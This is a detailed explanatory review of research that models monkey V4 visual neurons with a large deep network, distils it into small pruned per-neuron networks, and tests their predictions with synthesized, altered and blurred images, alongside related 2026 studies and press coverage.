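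Cowley's team next tested whether Bashivan's pictures, which were grey and showed objects pasted onto unrelated backgrounds, made responses easier to predict. In one session, they showed a monkey 600 of these pictures and 600 colour photographs. ResNet50 scored 0.32 on the grey pictures and 0.28 on the photographs, too small a difference to explain the gap. The team therefore attributed the rest of it to the other laboratory's stricter rules for isolating cells and following them across sessions.

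Other results cast doubt on good isolation as the sole explanation. Pospisil and Bair applied the newer formula to the winning model of a 2019 V4 prediction contest and found the opposite pattern, with an average score of 0.57 for electrodes that picked up several cells and 0.35 for single cells. That comparison covers only seven recordings, but Cadena and colleagues had also recorded well-isolated cells, and their best V4 model explained only an eighth of the picture-driven variation. Bashivan's other requirement, that a neuron appear in several sessions, may matter more because it favours cells with steady responses.

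Cowley's team then tested the large model on Bashivan's neurons, which it had never been trained on. As with any new session, they fitted only the readouts. The median scores were:

| Neurons | Pictures | ResNet50 | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowley's | Bashivan's | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Bashivan's | Bashivan's | 0.60 | 0.62 |

The large model's advantage fell from 0.18 to 0.02. Cowley and colleagues had expected the model to do worse on unfamiliar neurons, and it did not, so they conclude that it generalises but loses the benefit of having trained on the neurons it is predicting. They also expect it to overtake ResNet50 on new neurons once it has trained on more neurons.

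The results better fit a less favourable explanation, which is that the large model probably learned much that is specific to the patches of cortex under three arrays, or to the way this laboratory records. ResNet50's rise from 0.43 to 0.60 suggests that Bashivan's neurons are easier to predict. If so, a generally better model of V4 should have scored higher on them too. But the large model, with its tens of millions of trained weights, predicted them hardly any better than a weighted sum of ResNet50's features. The four test sessions could not have revealed such specificity, because they came from the same arrays as the training sessions.

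A milder explanation may be that Bashivan's recordings contain too few pictures to fit the readouts well, which could limit both models to about 0.6. A test on a third laboratory's neurons, with more pictures, would help to decide whether this is the cause. The preprint's main text mentions only that the model predicted another study's neurons, and the near-tie with ResNet50 appears only in a supplementary figure.

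The near-tie matters less for the next step, shrinking the model, because each compact model copies the large model's predictions for one of the 219 neurons in the test sessions, where the large model has a clear lead.

### V4 prediction in 2026

Recent studies use a similar design but report their accuracy in other units. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) also passed pictures through a fixed version of ResNet50 and trained a nonlinear readout for each V4 neuron. They showed between 7,500 and 15,000 different pictures per session, several times as many as Cowley's team did. They kept a neuron for further analysis if the model's predictions correlated with its average responses above 0.4. Of 394 V4 neurons, 52% passed, compared with 98% of 453 neurons in V1.

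Almost half of these V4 neurons had an ordinary R² below 0.16, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.4. The 0.16 isn't directly comparable with the much higher median of 0.60, because it has no noise correction and the two studies chose their neurons differently. Karantzas and colleagues suggest that V4's complex preferences lowered the scores, as did influences that their model leaves out, such as the preceding picture. Cowley's team showed a grey screen between pictures, which may have weakened that influence.

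*Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) uses another measure, the median correlation across 211 V4 neurons, with 480 pictures that range from natural scenes to pure texture. It follows Brain-Score's fitting method but reports the correlation rather than its square. This gives a higher number for the same fit, so a correlation of 0.77 is equivalent to an R² of 0.60.

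The 2019 contest winner can be compared more closely with the large model, because Pospisil and Bair scored it with the formula that Cowley's team later adopted. It scored 0.57 for electrodes that picked up several cells, close to the large model's 0.60, although the neurons and pictures differed. The large model's lead is therefore well established only over the nine networks that Cowley's team tested on its own recordings.

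## Shrinking the model to one small network per neuron

Cowley and colleagues trained a small network directly on each V4 neuron's recorded responses and got a median noise-corrected R² of 0.11, compared with 0.60 for the large model and 0.45 for ResNet50 with a fitted readout.

The network overfitted. It had about 136,000 weights, but one session provides a neuron's responses to only about 2,000 pictures. Its score was about as low as the 0.13 the team got from a ResNet50 with random weights, so it seems to have learned few useful features from the recordings.

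The large model doesn't overfit more than the small network, even though it has about 53 million trained weights. Cowley and colleagues explain this with Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin's "lottery ticket" idea. A large network contains a vast number of smaller subnetworks, and a few of them happen to start with random weights that train well. A small network has far fewer subnetworks that could start this way. This may be part of the reason, but the large model also starts from ResNet50's pretrained features, shares its trained layers across 44 sessions and averages 25 networks. The score of 0.11 therefore shows that the recordings are too few to train a small network from scratch. With enough examples, a small network might still be able to reproduce the neuron's responses.

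### Distillation

The team used the large model to produce those examples. The technique is called distillation, and Cowley's team took it from a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean. A large network, the teacher, labels a great many inputs, and a small network, the student, learns to reproduce the labels. For each of the 219 neurons in the test sessions, the procedure was:

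1. Fit a readout from the large model to the neuron's responses to half of the pictures in its session. Keep the other half for scoring.
2. Run 12 million photographs from the Flickr collection through the large model and store the predicted response to each one.
3. Train a new network to give the same number for the same photograph, by reducing the squared difference between the two.

The student never trains on a recorded spike. Its only contact with the neuron is through the teacher's predictions.

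Nobody could collect this many responses from a monkey. At 30,000 showings per session, 12 million photographs would take 400 sessions to show once each and 4,000 to show 10 times. The team recorded 50 sessions in about two years. The teacher's labels give the student 88 photographs for every weight, instead of 68 weights for every picture. The student saw each photograph only once, so it had no chance to memorise individual ones. The labels also don't vary from one showing to the next, unlike a neuron's spike counts.

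The student takes a colour picture of 112 by 112 pixels. Its first layer has 100 ordinary five-by-five-pixel filters, each with separate weights for red, green and blue. Four more layers follow, each with 100 separable five-by-five filters, which process each map separately and then mix the results. Layers 2 and 3 move their filters two pixels at a time, which shrinks the maps from 112 to 56 and then to 28 pixels across. After every layer, the network rescales its maps to a standard range and applies a ReLU. By the fifth layer, each value depends on a patch of the picture 49 pixels across, or roughly 3.5 to 5 degrees of visual angle. The team chose 100 filters per layer after trying other numbers.

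The student's readout multiplies each of the last 100 maps by its own 28 by 28 grid of weights and adds up the results. With 12 million labels, the team had enough data to train this full readout instead of the large model's factorized one, which can only represent a neuron as responding to every feature in the same places.

After every 500,000 photographs, the team slightly blurred the filters in layers 2 to 5 and the readout grids to make them easier to interpret. Some of the smoothness in the finished filters therefore comes from this blurring rather than from the neuron.

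### Pruning

A student with 100 filters per layer is already small, but some neurons may need fewer filters than others. An edge detector, for instance, might need fewer than a curve detector. The team therefore pruned each student separately.

The researchers showed the student model 5,000 random photographs and measured how much each filter's activity varied from picture to picture. In each layer, they removed the filters with the lowest variance, as many as they could while the rest still explained at least 90% of the variance in the layer's original output. Suppose a layer has five filters whose activity is uncorrelated, with variances of 50, 30, 12, 5 and 3, for a total of 100. Removing the last two leaves 92, which is allowed, but removing the third as well would leave only 80, so the layer keeps three filters.

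The team pruned the network from the readout back to layer 1, since the reverse order left about 100 more filters. They then retrained the pruned network on the large model's predictions, as before, to produce the compact model. Retraining matters because losses of up to 10% at each of six stages can add up, and the remaining filters have to compensate for those removed.

The team removed whole filters because removing single weights could have left many filters full of gaps, making them hard for a person to interpret. Ranking filters by variance also takes little computation, since one run through 5,000 photographs is enough to rank every filter in the network. But a filter with low variance can still be important. A filter with an activity of 10 for five of the 5,000 photographs and 0 for the rest has a variance of only about 0.1, while one with an activity of 0 for half the photographs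 and 1 for the other half has a variance of 0.25. This method would remove the first filter before the second, even if those five photographs contain exactly what the neuron prefers.

Abbasi-Asl and Yu (2021), in *Structural Compression of Convolutional Neural Networks with Applications in Interpretability*, measured importance more directly. They removed filters one at a time to see how much accuracy the network lost, permanently deleted the one that mattered least, and repeated the process. Each round took about 45 minutes, or 72 hours for the 96 filters in the first layer of AlexNet, an object-recognition network. Deleting several filters per round cut the total to 14 hours. This method would have been slow for Cowley's team, which had 219 networks with 600 filters each, counting the readout grids as filters.

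Like Cowley's team, Abbasi-Asl and Yu wanted smaller networks because they would be easier to interpret. When they removed half the filters from any one layer of AlexNet and retrained it, the network still classified 50–52% of pictures correctly, down from 57%. Many of the removed filters duplicated others, such as several that detected colour. That study dealt with image classifiers, but the two had also co-authored a 2018 paper on DeepTune, a framework for modelling V4 neurons. Abbasi-Asl later worked with Kamali, Suratgar and others on *Compression-enabled interpretability of voxelwise encoding models* (2025), which compressed networks that predict the activity of small blocks of brain tissue while people watch films. The compressed models were better at identifying which film clip a person had seen, and their interpretation was more stable.

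The preprint on the V4 work gives two rules for when to stop pruning. The methods section gives the 90% rule, but according to the main text, the team stopped when accuracy fell 5% below the large model's. A 5% relative drop from 0.60 would leave a score of 0.57. The reported score is 0.55, which fits only if the 5% means 0.05 on the R² scale. The methods section is detailed enough to follow, so its rule is safer for anyone repeating the work.

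### How accurate the compact models are

Across the 219 neurons, the compact models had a median noise-corrected R² of 0.55 and a median of 164 filters. The large model scored 0.60 with about 150,000 filters. The compact models kept two thirds of the large model's lead over ResNet50. The published abstract describes their accuracy as "comparable", which is fair, but the preprint's abstract uses the stronger word "equivalent".

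A median could hide a group of neurons that compress badly, so Cowley and colleagues compared the two models' scores neuron by neuron and found a correlation of 0.96. Neurons that the large model predicts well are also the ones that the compact models predict well, so the researchers conclude that compression didn't reduce accuracy more for any one type of neuron, such as dot detectors, than for the others. The correlation is good evidence against a large group of failures, but some of the agreement is expected because the compact models copy the large model and both models' scores for a neuron depend on the same noisy recordings. It could also miss a rare type with only two or three members among the 219 neurons.

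### What a student can and cannot inherit

The compact model trains only on the large model's predictions, so it has no information about the part of a neuron's response that the large model misses. If it also can't predict that part by luck, the scores follow a simple rule:

R² (compact model and neuron) = R² (large model and neuron) × R² (compact model and large model)

Under this rule, the student can't outscore its teacher, because the last term can't exceed 1. Dividing the two medians gives 0.55 / 0.60 ≈ 0.92, so a typical compact model reproduces roughly 92% of the variation in the large model's predictions. The figure is approximate because the rule doesn't have to hold exactly for medians. A student could still outscore its teacher on a single neuron if its copying errors cancelled some of the teacher's mistakes.

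Within that limit, a compact model of one neuron benefits from far more data than that neuron's own responses, which is why it works when direct training fails. It contains no part of ResNet50, but its training labels reflect the features that ResNet50 learned from more than a million labelled photographs, as well as the recordings from the other sessions and the other monkeys.

The compact models also inherit the large model's faults. The large model had almost no advantage over ResNet50 on another laboratory's neurons, possibly because it had learned features specific to three patches of cortex. If so, the compact models have the same specialisation, and removing it would require new recordings rather than more photographs.

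The choice of photographs also limits the compact models. The large model had also trained on gaudy images, synthesized pictures and dots, but the compact models learned to copy its predictions only for ordinary photographs, so they may not match it on other kinds of picture. In later experiments, the compact models greatly overestimated how strongly neurons would respond to images synthesized to excite them.

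Distillation copies the large model's outputs but not the steps that produce them. The large model passes a picture through dozens of layers, while the compact model predicts nearly the same response with five layers and a readout. Its filters are therefore a new solution to the same problem and don't reveal how the large model works.

The team concludes that current task-driven models are larger "by orders of magnitude" than they need to be. The results support this for storing and running a finished model of one neuron, but the team relied on a network of 60 million parameters, part of it trained for object recognition, to find that model. Abbasi-Asl and Yu note that small image classifiers trained from scratch can match pruned ones if researchers search for the right design. That may hold where labelled pictures are plentiful, but there were far too few V4 recordings for this approach.

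### Counting the parameters

According to the preprint, a compact model has about 50 filters in each early layer and 5 to 10 in each late one. The table lists the number of weights in the student before pruning and in an illustrative compact model with 164 filters, the median total. Each filter in layers 2 to 5 has 25 weights, plus one mixing weight for every filter in the next stage.

| Stage | Filters before pruning | Weights before pruning | Filters after pruning | Weights after pruning |
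|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 100 | 7,500 | 50 | 3,750 |
| Layer 2 | 100 | 12,500 | 50 | 3,700 |
| Layer 3 | 100 | 12,500 | 49 | 1,470 |
| Layer 4 | 100 | 12,500 | 5 | 150 |
| Layer 5 | 100 | 12,500 | 5 | 150 |
| Readout | 100 | 78,400 | 5 | 3,920 |
| Total | 600 | 135,900 | 164 | 13,140 |

The rescaling steps add a few hundred more parameters. The example is about 4,600 times smaller than the large model, close to the reported 5,000. A model with 10 filters in each late stage would have about 18,000 weights, mostly because each readout grid has 784 weights.

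Most of the shrinking happened before pruning. Replacing the 60-million-parameter model with a student of 136,000 parameters cut the size by a factor of about 440, and pruning the student cut it by another factor of 10. The team kept none of the large model's weights; they trained the student as a new network and then looked for unnecessary parts in it. Two press accounts get this wrong. ScienceBlog's *Shrunken AI Models Reveal How the Brain’s Visual Neurons Actually Work* attributes the result to most of the 60 million parameters being redundant, and NPR's *Scientists make a pocket-sized AI brain with help from monkey neurons* describes the team looking for unnecessary parts of the original model.

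### Why the published figures differ

In their *Nature* abstract, Cowley and colleagues describe a large model with 60 million parameters and compact models with 5,000 times fewer, or 12,000 per neuron. NPR's "just 10,000 variables" is probably this number rounded down. ScienceBlog gives both "roughly 10,000 parameters" and "5,000 times smaller", which together would imply a large model of 50 million parameters, so one of the two must be rounded.

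In its release, Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory instead says the model shrank to "about 1/1,000 the size". That figure may have been carried over from Cowley's 2022 conference abstract, which described a large model of 90 million parameters and compact models 1,000 times smaller, or about 90,000 parameters each. It could also be a ratio of filter counts, since 150,000 / 164 is about 915. The ratio is lower for filters than for parameters because the large model's filters are bigger, averaging about 400 weights each, including mixing weights, compared with about 80 in the example above. For parameters, the ratio to use is 5,000.

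The preprint also describes the compact models as about 500 times smaller than ResNet50. But 500 times 12,000 is 6 million parameters, and all of ResNet50 has about 25 million. The comparison therefore seems to cover only ResNet50's layers up to the middle layer that predicts V4 best.

The usual storage format takes 4 bytes per parameter, so a model with 12,000 parameters fills 48 kilobytes, which fits easily into an email. A model with 60 million fills 240 megabytes, which is too large for most email services. Cowley told NPR that the small model is "something we could send in a tweet or an email", but 12,000 numbers would not fit into the 280 characters of an ordinary tweet.

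### Small for one neuron

All these figures are for a single neuron. The 219 compact models together have about 2.6 million parameters and take up 10.5 megabytes. That would still fit into an email, but it is only 23 times smaller than the large model. Compact models for 5,000 neurons would have 60 million parameters in total.

Even so, adding a neuron to the large model takes about as many new parameters as a whole compact model, because each of the large model's 25 networks needs 561 readout weights per neuron, about 14,000 in all. Most of the large model's 60 million parameters are a fixed set that all neurons share, which the compact models don't need.

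The number of filters is more of a problem for understanding V4 as a whole. A person can look through one model's 164 filters in an afternoon, but 219 models have about 36,000, and V4 has far more than 219 neurons. ScienceBlog calls it an open question whether the method scales to the millions of cells in the cortex. The total would fall if models of different neurons could share filters, and Cowley's team tested this by training one small network with shared early layers for all 219 neurons.

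## Testing the small models on living neurons

With a median score of 0.55, the compact models predict responses to new photographs fairly well, but they may not respond to the same features as the neurons. Features in photographs tend to occur together. For example, a neuron might respond to small dark dots while its model responds to fur. Many photographs of animals contain both fur and dark eyes, so the model's predictions would often be correct, and testing it on more animal photographs wouldn't reveal the mistake. Blurring the eyes would reveal it by lowering the neuron's response but not the model's prediction.

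Random photographs rarely contain what a selective neuron responds to most. A model can therefore score well by ranking weak and moderate responses correctly, even if it is wrong about the strongest ones.

Cowley and colleagues therefore ran what they call causal tests. They fitted compact models to data from earlier recording sessions, used each model to find or make pictures that should raise or lower a neuron's response, and showed those pictures to the monkey in a later session. The tests were causal in the sense that the team changed what the monkey saw and measured how the firing changed. They did not alter anything in the brain, so the tests can show which features drive a neuron but not how the brain detects them.

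Two of the three monkeys took part. The team built the tested models the same way as the final 219, but from fewer sessions, because only recordings made before a test could be used.

### Finding the picture with the highest prediction

To find each model's preferred pictures, the team ran 500,000 random photographs through it and kept the ones with the highest predicted responses. The best possible picture might not be among these photographs, so the team also synthesized pictures by gradient ascent.

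Training a network adjusts its weights and leaves the pictures alone. Gradient ascent keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture:

1. Start with random noise. A picture of 112 by 112 pixels has 37,632 colour values, and the team drew each one at random around a medium brightness of 128.
2. Run the picture through the compact model to get a predicted response.
3. Calculate how much the prediction would change if each colour value rose slightly. These 37,632 numbers are the gradient, and one backward pass through the network gives all of them.
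4. Smooth the gradient, multiply it by 10 and add it to the picture.
5. Repeat from step 2 up to 1,000 times, or until the prediction stops changing. Blur the picture slightly every 50 rounds.

For example, suppose raising one colour value by 1 adds 0.3 to the prediction, while raising another by 1 subtracts 0.1. If both values start at 128, the first becomes 131 and the second 127. The prediction rises by about 3 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1 = 1. The gradient then needs recalculating, because the changed picture may switch some of the model's ReLUs on or off.

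The smoothing in steps 4 and 5 keeps the result from straying too far from natural-looking images. The finished pictures contained edges, curves, dots and textures, which fits what earlier studies had found in V4.

### Stronger and weaker responses

The team showed one monkey a single maximizing photograph and a single synthesized image per model, and showed the other monkey ten of each. Random photographs in the same session provided the comparison. Two further tests, with slightly altered and partly blurred pictures, followed the same plan. The average changes in the neurons' responses, with standard errors, were:

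| Picture | Compared with | Change in response |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizing photograph | Random photographs | +137% (± 9) |
| Synthesized maximizing image | Random photographs | +153% (± 11) |
| Picture altered slightly to raise the response | The unaltered picture | +84% (± 6) |
| Picture altered slightly to lower the response | The unaltered picture | −33% (± 3) |
| Maximizing photograph, blurred where the model predicts the largest drop | The unblurred photograph | −46% (± 4) |
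| Maximizing photograph, blurred in random places | The unblurred photograph | −4% (± 2) |

The results for maximizing photographs and synthesized images cover 78 neurons. At the average increase, a neuron that fires 20 spikes per second for a typical random photograph would fire about 47 for a maximizing photograph and 51 for a synthesized image. The averages use each neuron's percentage change, so neurons that barely respond to random photographs count heavily. For example, a rise from 2 spikes per second to 8 counts as 300%, while the larger rise from 40 to 60 counts as 50%.

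A follow-up from the same laboratory, *A Tale of Two Tails* (Gondur, Stan and colleagues, 2026), gives a measure that avoids this problem. It reused the compact models and reported further tests from the same recording periods. For a typical neuron, the median response to the model's preferred photographs was higher than 98.5% of the responses to random ones. The session had about 750 random photographs, so about 11 of them drew a stronger response than that median. Some of those 11 probably ranked so high because of noise in the recorded averages. Even so, the photographs the models chose from half a million were typically near the top of a random sample of several hundred, rather than far above it.

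### Slight alterations

Maximizing images are a coarse test because they push neurons well beyond their usual range, so the team also slightly altered ordinary photographs. They used gradient ascent to raise the model's prediction or gradient descent to lower it, and stopped after 50 steps or once the colour values had changed by an average of 10 on the scale from 0 to 255. The altered pictures still looked much like the originals.

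Researchers in computer vision call such pictures adversarial images, because similar alterations can expose a fault in a recognition network by making it misname an object that people still recognise easily. If the compact model had been faulty, the images would have changed its prediction but not the neuron's response. Instead, the neurons' responses changed in the predicted directions. Almost any small change to a photograph would satisfy the limit of 10, so a model with the wrong features would be unlikely to find the few changes that affect the neuron.

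The 84% rise and the 33% fall are not directly comparable, because a response can't fall by more than 100% but can rise by more than that. Cowley's team deliberately allowed larger changes than are usual in computer vision, so that the monkey could tell the two pictures apart. The test therefore doesn't show that V4 neurons react to changes too small to see.

### Blurring parts of a photograph

To test whether a model responds to the right part of a picture, the team blurred one small patch of a photograph at a time and recalculated the prediction. The prediction fell if the patch contained something that excited the model and rose if it contained something that reduced the model's response. With one model and a photograph of a squirrel, blurring the eyes lowered the prediction, while blurring the fur or the edges around the left eye raised it.

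The team then showed a monkey several photographs, each in 25 versions with a different patch blurred. They report that the neurons' responses largely followed the predictions, including the rises, but they show only examples and give no overall score.

For the test in the table, the team started with each model's maximizing photograph and repeatedly blurred whichever patch lowered the model's prediction most. In the control pictures, they blurred the same number of pixels in random places. This control rules out the explanation that neurons simply respond less to any partly blurred picture.

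The test is weaker evidence that the model identified the right feature. Many V4 receptive fields are much smaller than the pictures, so many of the random patches probably lay outside the neuron's receptive field, where blurring would have little effect. A model that captured only the receptive field's location could have produced part of the gap between 46% and 4%. Blurring random patches inside the receptive field would have been a stricter control. The single-patch examples help address this problem, because a model that captured only the location could not predict that blurring some patches would raise the response.

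### Where the predictions failed

The models overestimated the responses to synthesized images. On average, they predicted 112 more spikes per second for these images than for maximizing photographs, or about 11 more spikes in the 100-millisecond counting window. But the neurons responded about equally to both, and the small difference was well within the range expected by chance.

Cowley and colleagues measured the errors with an ordinary coefficient of determination:

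R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the mean)

The R² was −26 for synthesized images. Suppose, for example, that three neurons fire 40, 60 and 80 spikes per second, and their models predict 125, 145 and 165. Each prediction is 85 too high, so the squared errors add up to 3 × 85² = 21,675. The recorded responses differ from their mean of 60 by −20, 0 and 20, and the squares of these differences add up to 800. R² is then 1 − 21,675 / 800, or about −26. Predicting 60 for every neuron would have given an R² of 0.

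The predictions in this example are in perfect order, and a score based on correlation would be 1. The noise-corrected R² is such a score, so it would not reveal an error like this. It also compares one neuron's responses across many pictures, whereas the −26 compares the responses of many neurons, each to its own preferred image.

For maximizing photographs, the same measure was 0.2, only slightly better than guessing the average response for every neuron, though Cowley and colleagues describe these predictions as relatively intact. Some error was inevitable, because the figure isn't corrected for noise and a neuron's general level of firing can change between sessions. But those problems affect both kinds of picture, so they can't explain the drop from 0.2 to −26.

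The models' overestimates for synthesized pictures come largely from how the pictures were made. Every model overestimates a neuron's response to some pictures and underestimates it for others, and a search for the highest prediction favours the overestimates. A search through 500,000 photographs can exploit only the errors that occur in those photographs, but gradient ascent uses the model's weights to adjust every pixel, so it can build a picture around the model's errors. A compact model's output is also a weighted sum with no upper limit, while a real neuron has a maximum firing rate. The compact models had trained only on photographs, so training had not corrected their errors on synthesized pictures. Cowley and colleagues suggest training on more unnatural pictures to fix this.

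The synthesized images drove the neurons much harder than random photographs did, as the compact models predicted. But the models did not accurately predict the size of the difference, and they were wrong about which of their two kinds of maximizing image would drive the neurons harder. These results only partly support the preprint's conclusion that the models accurately capture neurons' preferences even for pictures unlike those in their training.

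Researchers who want to excite a V4 neuron can use photographs instead of synthesizing images. Gondur and colleagues found that photographs also suppressed neurons better than synthesized images did. They found synthesized images poor for training new models to copy the compact models, probably because such images vary too little and look too unlike photographs.

The drawback of using photographs is that searching them takes a lot of computation. For one compact model, the highest prediction rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of photographs grew tenfold. The top-ranked photographs did not look like those from 30 million until the search covered a million, so the 500,000 in the original tests may have been slightly too few. Gondur and colleagues built a search tool, ImageBeagle, that moves from one photograph to whichever similar one has the highest prediction, and occasionally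 jumps to a different part of the collection. After about 10,000 predictions, it often found a photograph that came close to the best of the 30 million.

### Pairing neurons with models

The team could not be sure of finding the same neurons again in a later session, so after each test they matched each neuron to a model. They compared the neuron's responses with every model's predictions for all the pictures in the session except the maximizing and adversarial images, and chose the model with the highest noise-corrected R². They looked at the neuron's responses to that model's test pictures only after choosing the match.

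The team paired each neuron with a model using pictures other than the maximizing images. Choosing the model whose maximizing image drove the neuron hardest would have made the test circular, because one of the images is bound to produce the strongest response.

The researchers paired each neuron with the best-fitting of dozens of models, which may have come from a neighbouring cell with similar preferences. The tests therefore show that a model can predict the preferences of a neuron it fits well, but not that a model fitted to a particular neuron still works for that neuron days later.

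Bad matches between models and neurons make the models look worse than they are. In a separate test on five neurons that seemed to prefer dots, the synthesized images did not significantly increase one neuron's response. Cowley and colleagues suggest that the electrodes could no longer reach the original neuron, or that they had paired it with the wrong model.

The preprint also doesn't explain why it reports only 78 neurons. According to its session list, every session with maximizing images or other causal tests had at least 56 neurons in one monkey and 49 in the other, so one session from each should give more than 100. If the team left out neurons without a good match, the averages describe only the more successful pairs.

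A more serious concern is that some pictures may excite V4 neurons in general. In that case, a photograph chosen to maximize a neuron's predicted response would excite it more than random photographs would, even if the model of that neuron were wrong. Karantzas and colleagues found signs of this in their own models of V4. A photograph that strongly activated one neuron was more likely to strongly activate others, even though the researchers had adjusted all the pictures to the same contrast.

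Cowley's team could have checked this with their existing recordings. In each session, they recorded every neuron's responses to all the models' pictures, so they could have compared its response to its own model's picture with its responses to the others. The preprint does not report this comparison. Other evidence suggests that a general effect is not the whole explanation. Gondur and colleagues compared 34 properties of the compact models' preferred and least-preferred photographs, including contrast, brightness and colour. Individual models showed large differences, but these mostly cancelled out across models. High contrast alone, for example, did not make a picture typical of those the models preferred.

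### Pictures that suppress a neuron

Many V4 neurons fire at a moderate rate even when the monkey sees a blank grey screen, so a picture can lower their firing as well as raise it. Karantzas and colleagues use the term dual-feature selectivity for neurons that one feature excites and a different feature suppresses. A maximizing image shows only the feature that excites such a neuron, so the neuron can seem to detect that feature and stay quiet otherwise.

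Skewness measures how asymmetric a neuron's response distribution is. A neuron that responds weakly to most photographs and strongly to a few has a distribution with one long tail and a high skewness. A skewness near 0 means very weak responses are about as common as very strong ones. Gondur and colleagues found a median skewness of 0.87 for the 219 V4 neurons, compared with 2.06 for units in the middle layer of ResNet50.

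The team then tested the least-preferred pictures on living neurons. Each compact model ranked 500,000 photographs, and the team showed the monkeys the 10 or 12 with the lowest predicted responses. For a typical neuron, only 5.5% of random photographs produced a response below the median response to these pictures. The neurons also fired less during the least-preferred pictures than during the grey screen that followed. So most of these pictures contained something that suppressed the neuron, rather than just lacking anything it responded to.

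One weakness of this evidence is that an electrode may pick up several cells at once. Adding their spikes makes the distribution of responses more symmetrical, even if each cell's own distribution has only one tail. If two independent cells each have a skewness of 2 and equally variable responses, their combined spike count has a skewness of 2 / √2, or about 1.4, and with four such cells it falls to 1.

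Karantzas and colleagues checked by hand that their recordings came from single cells, which largely removes this objection. They also measured each neuron's baseline before the pictures appeared, so a rebound after suppression could not have raised the baseline. Of the 205 V4 neurons they could model well enough, they classed 168 as non-sparse, meaning their predicted responses had a skewness below 2. That is 82% of the modelled neurons but only 43% of the 394 they recorded. The cut-off is a matter of convenience, since skewness varied continuously across neurons.

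For these 168 neurons, the least activating pictures shared particular contours, colours or textures, and were as similar to one another as the most activating ones were. For each neuron, the researchers also mapped about 200,000 pictures by their similarity to its most and least activating pictures. A straight-line fit to position on the map explained 23% of the variation in the model's predicted responses, compared with 4% when random pictures were the reference points. Replacing only one of the two sets with random pictures also made the fit worse, so both sets provide information about the neuron.

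Unlike Gondur and colleagues, Karantzas and colleagues did not show their chosen pictures to the animals in a new session. They checked how the test pictures with the highest and lowest predictions ranked in existing recordings, and checked the rest with a second model of a different design. In a 2025 version of the paper, they also wrote that equalising contrast ensured that differences in response reflected features. In the version published in November 2026, they wrote only that it reduces the influence of contrast, and that some effect on suppression may remain.

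A maximizing image gives limited information about a neuron. Gondur and colleagues trained new networks to copy the compact models from fewer than 5,000 photographs. Networks trained only on preferred photographs did worse than those trained on random ones, while networks trained on a mixture of preferred and least-preferred photographs did better. People showed a similar pattern when they guessed which of two pictures would produce a larger response in a compact model. Seeing the model's preferred photographs beforehand helped little, but seeing both its preferred and least-preferred photographs improved their guesses.

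The compact models correctly picked out photographs that suppress neurons as well as ones that excite them. A researcher has to identify a neuron's preferred and least-preferred features separately, because among the 219 models, two with similar preferred features usually had different least-preferred ones.

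## What the small models compute

The compact models are small enough for a person to examine their filters and look for how a network gets from pixels to a response. Showing a monkey chosen pictures can reveal what drives a V4 neuron, but not these intermediate steps. Cowley's team first compared all 219 models with one another and then studied the inner workings of one.

### Many filters early, few late

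Nearly every model kept around 50 filters in each of layers 1 to 3, but only 5 to 10 in layer 4, layer 5 and the readout. Cowley and colleagues call this drop the consolidation step. They had considered that the number of filters might instead rise from layer to layer, as it does in the most successful recognition networks, or differ greatly between models if some neurons need more filters than others.

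The drop occurs because layer 3's mixing weights add roughly 50 filtered maps in only a few combinations. A model with five filters in layer 4 needs five combinations, so it has about 50 × 5 = 250 mixing weights in layer 3. These weights largely determine which early features raise the predicted response and which lower it.

The order of pruning did not cause the drop in filters from the early layers to the late ones. The team had started at the readout and worked backwards. When they pruned from layer 1 onwards instead, the median model kept 264 filters rather than 164, but the late layers still had far fewer than the early ones.

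The models' shared design may still contribute to the drop in the number of maps. A compact model predicts a single number, so it needs fewer maps at the end than a recognition network that must distinguish a thousand categories. All 219 models also started with the same five layers and reduce the size of their maps for the last time in layer 3, which may be why the drop comes at the same place in almost all of them. The preprint presents this regularity as a sign that consolidation is "a hallmark of V4 processing". Training models with more layers, or with the size reduction in other layers, would show how much of the pattern comes from V4 and how much from the design.

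### Similar early layers, different outputs

The team compared the models' filters by their weights. It drew two separate sets of 100 filters from the same layer across the models and looked for pairs with matching patterns, such as two filters for the same slanted edge. Filters in layers 2 and 3 matched better than filters in layers 4 and 5. The team did not compare layer 1 with the others because it had not blurred that layer's filters during training.

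They also used centered kernel alignment (CKA) to compare the activity that photographs produce in each layer. CKA compares how similar the activity is for pairs of photographs, instead of matching individual maps, because two models can have different numbers of filters in a different order. Suppose that, in one model, two photographs of brick walls produce similar activity, while a brick wall and a clear sky produce very different activity. CKA is high if the same pairs are similar, and the same pairs different, in the other model. A score of 1 means the similarities in the two models match for all pairs, apart from an overall scale, and a score near 0 means they are unrelated.

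CKA scores, computed on 10,000 random photographs for nearly 24,000 pairs of models, were much higher for layers 1 and 2 than for layers 3 and 4. At the output, where each model gives one number per photograph, CKA is the squared correlation between two models' predictions. It averaged 0.11, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.33.

CKA was even lower in layer 5, before the readout gives more weight to some places than to others. The low CKA between outputs is therefore probably not just due to neurons preferring the same feature in different places, which would also make them respond to different photographs. Cowley and colleagues conclude that each neuron specialises in its own way.

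The team found that layer 3 is similar across models in its weights but not in its activity, probably because of the mixing weights. Its filters process features that the models share, but its output is already a combination specific to one neuron.

These similarities are weak evidence about the brain. All 219 compact models learned from the same large model and the same photographs, so they might have developed similar early filters even if the real neurons had quite different inputs.

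### One network for all 219 neurons

If the early filters are interchangeable, one set should serve every neuron. To test this, the team trained a single small network to predict all 219 neurons, again by distillation but without pruning. They varied the number of filters in each of the first three layers from 5 to 200. Layers 4 and 5 always had 100 filters each, and every neuron had its own readout.

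Ten filters in each of the three early layers were enough to predict the neurons' responses better than ResNet50 with fitted readouts did. Accuracy began to level off at around 50 filters per layer. The pictures that maximised the predicted responses looked much the same with 50 filters as with 100 or 200.

The team then checked whether any set of filters would work. They froze the early filters at their random starting values and trained all the other weights, including the mixing weights. This network predicted the neurons less well than one with trained filters, so the particular filters matter. The gap narrowed as the number of filters grew. Cowley and colleagues had expected this, because a large enough set of random filters preserves all the information in a picture, and later layers can extract the relevant parts.

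Sharing also reduces the total size. The 219 separate compact models have about 2.6 million parameters in total, while the network with 50 filters in each early layer has about 220,000 weights, calculated from the layer sizes in the preprint. About 190,000 of these weights are in the readouts.

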